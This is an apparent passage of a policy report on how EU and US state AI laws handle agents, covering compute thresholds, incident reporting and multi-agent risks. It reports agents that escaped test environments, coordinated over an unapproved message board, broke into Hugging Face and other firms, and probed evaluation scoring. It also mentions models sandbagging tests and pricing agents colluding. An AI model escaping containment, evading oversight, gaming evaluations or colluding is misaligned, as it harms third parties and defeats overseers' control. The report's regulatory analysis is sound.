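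The state laws are weaker than the Code on testing. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but none of the three texts requires it to test the model with tools or a scaffold. The developer also sets its own criteria for when a changed model needs a new report. If A left an existing model's weights unchanged but gave it the ability to control a computer, A would decide under its own framework whether this was a substantial modification. The Code, by contrast, expressly counts versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model.

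Illinois's audit won't necessarily close this gap. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. A framework with little in it about agents could pass if the developer followed it and covered each topic on the list.

### Models that act without human supervision

All three laws are built around "catastrophic risk", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their definitions as "virtually identical". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than fifty people die or suffer serious injury, or which causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

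- provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

A chatbot could provide the help with a weapon, but the second and third items describe agents, because a model needs a scaffold and tools to steal money or attack a hospital's network. The laws still attribute the conduct to the model and place the duties on the company that trained it.

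Other definitions confirm that developers have to consider agents built by other firms. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for combination with other software, as A does when it sells access to B. The laws exclude harm from such a combination only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A theft planned by an agent's model would hardly meet that exception, even if another company had written the scaffold.

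The second item covers attacks by autonomous agents more clearly than attacks in which a criminal works closely with an agent. If someone tells an agent to attack a power company and leaves it alone, nobody supervises the attack. If the same person reviews and approves every step, the developer could argue that the conduct had human supervision. This is an odd result, since the second attack may do the same damage. A court might answer that "meaningful" supervision must be meant to prevent harm, but the laws don't define the word.

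It is also unclear what counts as a "single incident", because none of the three laws specifies how to count. Suppose thousands of instances of one agent use small, separate frauds to take $2,000 from each of 600,000 bank accounts over four months, for a total of $1.2 billion. An authority could treat this as one incident because the same model committed every fraud in the same way, or as 600,000 thefts, each far below the threshold.

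B has no duties under these laws unless it trains a frontier model itself, and C has none. The agent is relevant only as one way A's model might cause a catastrophe.

### Twenty models and a thousand copies

The thresholds apply to the compute used to train a single model, so they can miss an agent made of several. For example, a company could separately train twenty models, using 9 × 10^24 operations for each, to specialise in tasks such as planning, coding and persuasive writing. It could then connect them through an orchestrator and sell the result as one agent.

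The twenty models together took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train, which is eighteen times the EU threshold and nearly twice the American one. But each model's training compute is only 90% of the EU threshold and 9% of the American one, so no model passes either threshold.

| Case | Training compute that counts | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
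| Twenty separate models in one agent | 9 × 10^24 for each | No | No |
| A thousand copies of one model | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| One model with further training for agent tasks | 6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A prosecutor in California might try to treat the twenty as one model. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to the EU's definition of an AI system. Under that definition, the whole agent might count as a single model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations. But the rest of the statute weighs against this reading, because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular and distinguishes a model from the software that people combine with it. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the company had trained all twenty together as parts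 of one network.

The answer is less certain if the twenty are specialised versions of one base model. Suppose the company used 8 × 10^24 operations to train the base and another 10^24 to train each version. Each version would then have taken 9 × 10^24 operations, including the base, but all the training together would have taken 2.8 × 10^25. The EU Code treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as one model, so the AI Office might add up all the training and conclude that the model exceeds 10^25. But the Code's definition applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class, and it doesn't settle how to count operations towards the threshold. The question wouldn't arise in the American states, because even the combined total is below 10^26.

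The Commission could also try to designate the planning model if that model could do the work of a frontier model by directing the other nineteen. Annex XIII includes access to tools in the assessment of capabilities, and the Code counts other AI models among the tools a model may have. Designation seems legally possible but untidy, because the planning model might be harmless once disconnected from the others.

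Adding up the compute would not measure the danger well either. Twenty models trained at 9 × 10^24 are not as capable as one model trained at 1.8 × 10^26. They may all fail at the same difficult step, particularly if they were trained on similar data. But they can divide a task, check each other's work and try twenty approaches at once. So each model's compute may understate what the agent can do, while the sum probably overstates it.

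Running a thousand copies of one model requires no further training, so the training compute figure stays at 9 × 10^24. The copies do use more computing as they run, but none of the thresholds includes it.

Counting the computation used to run the model would not help much. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to process each token, or fragment of a word. A thousand copies that each process fifty tokens a second would use about 3 × 10^23 operations in a year, or 3 to 4% of what the training took. A million copies would pass 10^25 operations in about twelve days, whether they were answering homework questions or attacking servers.

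### Should the model remain the trigger?

Keeping the model as the trigger for regulation is practical because the most capable models come from a few companies with the expertise to test them. A regulator can know all of these companies, read their reports and employ enough specialists to question their tests, but it could not do this for every firm that connects a model to an email account.

Their safeguards also carry over to agents. If A trains its model to refuse to write ransomware, every agent built on that model starts out refusing too.

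Compute also has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does fairly well on all three criteria. By contrast, nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists, and a user may change an agent's permissions several times a day.

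The compute threshold is a poor proxy for what an agent can do. It misses the twenty-model agent and may also cover models that are no longer exceptional. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or exploring criteria based on capability. California's legislature acknowledged the opposite problem, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

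Safeguards in the model have limits too. An agent can cause harm through a series of requests that each look harmless, and A may see only some of them if the agent also uses other companies' models. If A has published the weights, someone can retrain the model to stop refusing. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, A also cannot foresee every risk that a particular set of tools creates.

#### Triggers based on capability

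Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found them in every policy it studied in 2024. They cover abilities such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or replicating autonomously. The EU Code requires similar risk tiers, and the American laws require large developers to define their own thresholds. But these duties apply only once a company is covered by the rules, usually because it has passed the compute threshold.

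A law could instead require any developer to act if its model, in a good scaffold, could copy itself to other computers or work on a cyberattack for a week. This would cover a strong model trained with little compute, but someone would have to test many weaker models to find the few that qualify. The results would also depend on the scaffold, which the developer would often choose. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and perform worse than they can, a behaviour that the EU Code includes in its definition of deception.

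#### Triggers based on permissions

A rule could apply to any agent that can transfer more than €1 million a day without human approval, or that administers a hospital's network. It would cover the twenty-model agent regardless of how it was trained, and would place the duty on the company that granted the access and can withdraw it.

The rule would reach many more companies, including ones with no AI specialists. Companies could also avoid it by dividing the permissions among several agent instances. Twenty instances with a limit of €50,000 each can move the same €1 million. To prevent this, the law would have to apply to the combined permissions of related instances, which would require a test for which instances belong together.

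#### Triggers based on scale of use

EU law already has a test of this kind. Under Annex XIII, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts.

This counts a model's customers rather than the agents they run. A bank that runs a thousand instances and a florist who runs one each count as one business user. A count of running instances would reflect the risk better but would be hard to verify, since an orchestrator can start and close hundreds of sub-agents within an hour. Under such a count, a thousand diary assistants would also rank as more dangerous than one agent that controls a power station.

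#### Combining the triggers

These triggers suit different risks. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon depends mostly on its weights, so it makes sense to regulate the developer and use compute as a first filter to decide who must test. An agent that empties a company's accounts may need only modest abilities and very broad access. For that risk, it would be more effective to place a duty on whoever grants the access, though the duty would have to be light enough for ordinary businesses to follow. This duty need not weaken those of model developers, because A would still have to test its model as part of an agent.

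The first opportunity to reconsider the American thresholds is in California, where the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations for updating the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027. It could propose a different threshold for the model or the company without considering who runs the agents. New York and Illinois have given their agencies the wider task of recommending any changes to the law as a whole, with first reports due in 2028 and 2029.

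## Incident reporting and the agent intrusions of 2026

Laws on the most capable models also require developers to tell an authority when a model causes serious harm. In the summer of 2026, agents from several AI laboratories broke into other organisations' systems. The laboratories were testing these agents and had not supplied them to customers, so it is unclear whether the reporting rules applied.

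### The intrusions

In the largest attack, on 11–13 July, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agent instances had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. In July, Stan (2026) wrote in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the purpose of the attack was to cheat in the evaluation. METR later concluded, more narrowly, that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how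 the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests it had misconfigured, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

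In the terms of the hypothetical case, only Company A was involved. It trained the model, built the scaffold and ran the test, so nobody can blame a customer or a downstream firm. Responsibility is easier to assign than in C's ranking, but whether the AI Act applies is less clear.

### Were the models on the market?

The AI Act's model duties apply to providers that place a GPAI model on the EU market, meaning they supply it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a GPAI model in Article 3(63) goes further and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

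Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these provisions might hinder the investigation. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the arguments on both sides.

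An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The exclusions may apply differently to the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which implies that Sol was already on sale. If Sol was on the EU market by July, the exclusions do not help OpenAI much, because they cover only work done before release. OpenAI would have had to manage Sol's systemic risks in its own tests as well as in customers' products.

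The unreleased model is a harder case for the Commission. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the unreleased model came from the same run as Sol, the AI Office could call it a new version of a model already on the market. Otherwise, the Commission would have to rely on the escape itself.

The first step of that argument is reasonable. Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act, and breaking into another company is hard to describe as testing the AI system that broke in. The second step relies on the article's statement that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial that gathers data on a system, and an accident is not a planned trial.

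The second step is weaker because, even without the exclusion, some provision has to bring the model within the Act, and a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone commercially. Treating the agent as a *system* in service would not help the Commission much either, since the Act's heaviest system duties cover the listed high-risk uses and regulated products, which do not include hacking tests.

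The Commission also makes an argument that does not depend on the escape. It told Soares that the duties to manage systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this by including risks that stem from a model's development. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, likewise says in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market.

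This works well for a model that the company eventually sells, because the AI Office can then examine how the company handled the risks before release. However, a developer whose model behaved dangerously in testing could cancel the release and argue that the Act had never applied to the model. Cancelling may be the safest choice, but the authorities would lose access to the case they most need to understand.

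Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act on a model before its release. He attributes this to the Act's origin as product legislation. The Act's wording favors the Commission's position on Sol, but Scannell's on an unreleased model from a separate training run. The same distinction may apply to Anthropic's three models, depending on which it had released when each breach occurred.

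### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Even if the Act applies, providers have to report only "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
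- serious harm to property or the environment

Unauthorised access to a computer system is not on the list. No one has reported deaths or injuries from the intrusions, and it would be hard to show that Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure or suffered irreversible disruption. The third item is the most likely to apply, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. If the agents obtained personal data about Hugging Face's European customers, the attack may qualify under that item.

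The GPAI Code of Practice is clearer, because it sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the Code's signatories. The two companies would find it hard to argue that an attack by their own agents was not reportable, unless they deny that the Code covers the models concerned.

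| Rule | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code sets 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for deaths, 2 for critical infrastructure |
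| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved. By OpenAI's account, it learned this on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies informed the Commission before going public, and Faegre Drinker dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July. OpenAI therefore told the Commission before the deadline, although an informal briefing may not have contained everything a report requires.

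OpenAI handled an earlier incident worse. In May, its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. If the Commission considers that report compulsory, it must also think the reporting duty can cover tests, despite its official's statement about not enforcing the Act in the testing phase.

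One weakness of starting the deadline when the developer learns of an intrusion is that a developer that reviews its logs twice a year can report later than one that reviews them every month. Anthropic's first breach dated from April but became public at the end of July. The victim may have less time to report than the developer of the intruding agent, because EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data.

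Agents sold to customers create a different gap. Suppose that B's office assistant broke into a supplier's computer system while C's staff were using it for correspondence. If the assistant is not high-risk, B has no duty to report under Article 73, although B has the best logs. A must report under Article 55 if its model poses systemic risk, but A might never hear of the break-in. All three companies could comply with the Act without telling the AI Office about it.

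### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not the model is for sale. A model in a laboratory test can therefore be the subject of an incident report if it meets the compute threshold.

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower. It includes:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury
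- harm from a catastrophic risk (mass casualties or extremely costly damage)
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three do not fit the known facts. The intrusions look like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but a loss of control counts only if it injures someone.

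The fourth does not require an injury, but it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, but it was designed to measure hacking. The exclusion concerns tests designed to find out whether a model will deceive its developer. A court would probably not extend it to every evaluation, because developers could then avoid reporting anything that happened in a test.

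An authority would still have to prove deception. The agents were meant to be isolated, but they communicated through a board that OpenAI had not approved. This got around a control, but it was deceptive only if the agents also concealed or misrepresented what they were doing. It is easier to argue that the incident meets the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision among the routes to catastrophe, and 700 coordinated agents have shown that they can carry out a small cyberattack.

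If SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, the deadline was 4 August. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

The attack would have fitted better under the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, which the state has since replaced. That version's list of safety incidents included a frontier model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if the behavior gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

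### One incident or 700

Neither law specifies how to count incidents that involve many agents. A single report seems natural for OpenAI's agents, which ran in one evaluation and attacked one company. But the 700 participants were separate instances, so each one's actions could arguably count as a separate incident.

The number of incidents counted affects penalties in California, where a large developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation. For an unreported attack by 700 agents, the developer could owe up to $1 million if the attack counts as one incident or, in theory, up to $700 million if it counts as 700. SB 53's wording supports the lower figure. Its item on deception refers to "a frontier model", so the count would be based on the one or two models involved, not on how many copies were running. In the EU, the number of incidents matters less because the maximum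 fine depends on the company's turnover.

How incidents are counted also affects reporting deadlines. If the attack is one incident, a single deadline runs from when the developer discovers the first few agents. If each agent is a separate incident, the developer could still be discovering incidents weeks later, each with its own deadline. Authorities would also receive hundreds of almost identical reports and might miss what connected them.

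The three Anthropic breaches are closer to separate incidents, since they had different victims. But they may share a cause in how Anthropic configured its tests, so a regulator would want to see them together.

A sensible rule would require one report for each connected event and make the developer state how many instances took part, which models they ran on and what permissions they had. An investigator would also want to know whether the roughly 500 OpenAI agents that did not join the attack refused, failed or never saw the messages. A report that recorded only "one incident, one victim" would omit this information, and finding it depends on logs that let investigators trace an act to one agent.

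### Who received the information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and soon used the mildest of them, formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the earlier date is more likely.

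Accounts of who received them also differ. Borak cites a Commission spokesman for requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, on safety, security and training. This can be read as meaning that all 30 had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq separates two sets of requests:

- Questions about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission has not named them.
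- Questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Soares describes a similar division. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

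According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's intrusions after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen mentioned requests in a speech in Dublin the same day but named no company. Constantin notes that her own publication had not verified the Euronews report.

The three subjects that Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August safety requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably received those requests. The AI Office may also have sent them further questions later. It would be wrong to say that 30 companies received questions about the intrusions.

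Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may understate their force. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, but a GPAI model provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The AI Office can ask these questions without first winning the argument about markets, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on sale, and how they contain a model during testing is evidence of how well they manage risk overall. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. The dispute over testing would matter more if the Commission tried to fine OpenAI for the attack itself. OpenAI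 could then also object that the attack ended before the power to fine began.

### Does the Commission already have the powers it needs?

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow development of the most capable models. Asked about his call, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen also praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents, while continuing to seek an international agreement.

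The European Commission's powers over a model on the market extend to its withdrawal or recall. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

Several of these powers do little about an agent in a laboratory, because a provider cannot recall a model it has not sold. Even when a model is on sale, Pandit points out, the provider can say that it has shut the model down and switched to another. He thinks regulators should explain which measures they could demand to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off internet access until a provider has fixed the safety problem. Such a measure would have been far more useful in July than a power to withdraw a product.

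Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees with the Commission that the AI Office has the legal powers. But he says the Office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately.

The investigation has continued, but the Commission does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine against either company by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting about losses of control on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews, the panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement.

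American authorities and litigants have used older laws, which do not depend on whether a model was on the EU market. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, says that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October. It also reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". That law concerns people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, so the nonprofit will presumably have to connect the agents' actions to something OpenAI knew.

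### Who has the staff to investigate

The AI Office supervises GPAI models and systems from the same corporate group, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities supervise most other systems.

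If the Act applies, the AI Office alone therefore has jurisdiction over an attack by OpenAI agents running on OpenAI's own model. If B's assistant carried out the same attack, the AI Office would investigate A's model and a national authority would investigate B's system, each starting with only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division complicates jurisdiction over agents and could delay intervention, a serious problem when an attack lasts three days.

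Published staff numbers for the AI Office measure different things and may count some of the same people, so they cannot simply be added together. Stan reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, counted everyone working on AI safety, before the enforcement powers began. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an expansion by 38 people at the end of July.

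The unit's 36 specialists could examine a few companies' safety reports, but an incident can produce far more material. The Hugging Face attack alone produced over 70,000 messages and files, or about 1,900 per specialist. The unit can hire outside experts and use software to sort the material, but it would also have to handle the Anthropic and Google cases and test new models. Virkkunen has promised more evaluation capacity by 2027, especially in cybersecurity.

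The AI Office can also learn about incidents from people outside its staff. AP reports that the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could use it to disclose an intrusion that a laboratory decided not to report. Mondaq explains that Article 89(2) allows a firm that builds on a model to complain about the model's provider. B could complain if A withheld information about a dangerous fault, but B would first have to suspect the fault.

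Enforcement by national authorities is less certain. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states designating these authorities and giving them enough resources. Most agents on sale come from firms like B, which build on another company's model, so most investigations of agents will begin with a national authority, which may have no staff who can read an agent's logs.

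## Rules for harm that arises between interacting agents

Several agents can each follow their instructions, stay within their permissions and still cause harm together. Nugteren quotes the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on this point: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Even an authority with enough staff to read an agent's logs may therefore find nothing wrong in them.

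### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures between interacting agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. Either rule works well when all drivers follow it, but the models failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes after this training, up from 2 of 40 before it.

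In a conflict, the agents' goals differ, and each can gain by doing something that leaves the group worse off. Suppose C's manager asks B's assistant to arrange a dinner, and the assistant holds tables at ten restaurants until the guests reply. If the assistants of 500 firms each do this for the same evening, they hold 5,000 tables for 500 dinners. The restaurants turn other customers away and then end up half empty. Hammond and colleagues report a similar pattern in GovSim, a test in which language-model agents share a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. The most advanced of the 15 models tested in 2024 avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases.

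Collusion is cooperation that harms others, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. They think more capable models could make conflict and collusion worse, because those harms come from agents pursuing their goals successfully.

### An experiment with pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each left its pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price, then learned the other's price and their own firm's sales and profit. They could see the last 100 rounds and leave notes for themselves, but they didn't know the demand formula and couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of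 collusion.

Each unit cost 1 to produce. The table gives each firm's profit per round, calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, a firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that round. If the rival responds and both prices fall to the competitive level, each firm earns about 11 less per round than before. A firm that expects this response has a reason to keep its price high.

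Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level over the last 50 rounds under both sets. They averaged 1.69 under the second, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's.

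To find out why, the researchers restarted runs from an early round and replaced an agent's notes with sentences about avoiding a price war, which led the agent to set higher prices. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by an average of 0.038. Concern about price wars therefore explains part of the result, although nobody had told the agents to avoid one.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

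### How far the result holds

Results are more mixed for other models and markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first instructions again led to higher prices. Of those runs, 76% ended above the competitive level, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. Under the second instructions, the average price fell below the competitive level.

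*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents and the number of sellers in a similar market, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to maximise long-term profit.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on rivals' prices | 7% |
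| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was weaker when the agents had different time horizons or data, and largely disappeared with five sellers. Different model sizes made little difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

An agent's scaffold can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market for identical goods, where the cheaper seller wins every customer and most standard pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that set a price every round after seeing the full price history could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and updated a pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive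 price when they faced copies of themselves. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model can miss the cause of high prices.

These are all simulations with few sellers. Keppo and colleagues note that firms adopted language-model pricing too recently for there to be much public data. They cite a study of older pricing algorithms by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted the algorithms. The simulations show that language-model agents can collude, but nobody has measured how common this is in real markets.

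### Why separate assessments miss the harm

Under the EU AI Act, an agent that sets prices in an ordinary shop is not high-risk, so its provider has no duty to assess it for collusion. Testing the agent alone might not reveal the problem anyway. Fish and colleagues first tested GPT-4 as the only seller in a market, and in all three runs it found the monopoly price, which is the right price for a seller without competitors. The harm appeared only when they added a second agent.

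Providers of high-risk systems have to consider reasonably foreseeable risks, but Nugteren points out that they cannot test an agent with every other agent it might encounter. She also thinks interaction risks are becoming harder to call unforeseeable, since firms now build agents specifically to work with other firms' agents. The GPAI Code of Practice mentions collusion, but Gardhouse and Oueslati object that it doesn't settle whether model providers are responsible for risks that arise only between agents.

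Finding the cause afterwards is also difficult. Nugteren cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and were uncertain about 15–30% of cases. If an incident involves several firms, there might also be no single agent that caused it.

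### What trading law requires

Financial regulators have dealt with interacting automated systems for years. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Nugteren puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, explained the mechanism in a joint report that September. A fund's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures price began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

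Nugteren describes the crash as a case in which no system malfunctioned. Each program did what its owner had specified, but selling regardless of price was a poor design. Testing in a simulated falling market might have revealed the danger.

The EU's main securities trading law, MiFID II, has applied since 2018. Article 17 requires firms to prevent their trading systems from working in a way that may "create or contribute to a disorderly market". A firm must therefore prevent its systems from contributing to a failure that several firms cause together. The detailed rules also require a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders.

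Exchanges must provide a realistic test environment, reject orders that exceed set limits and be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Brokers that give clients direct electronic access to an exchange must vet those clients, monitor their trading and limit it.

These controls can still fail. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest.

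### Competition law and pricing algorithms

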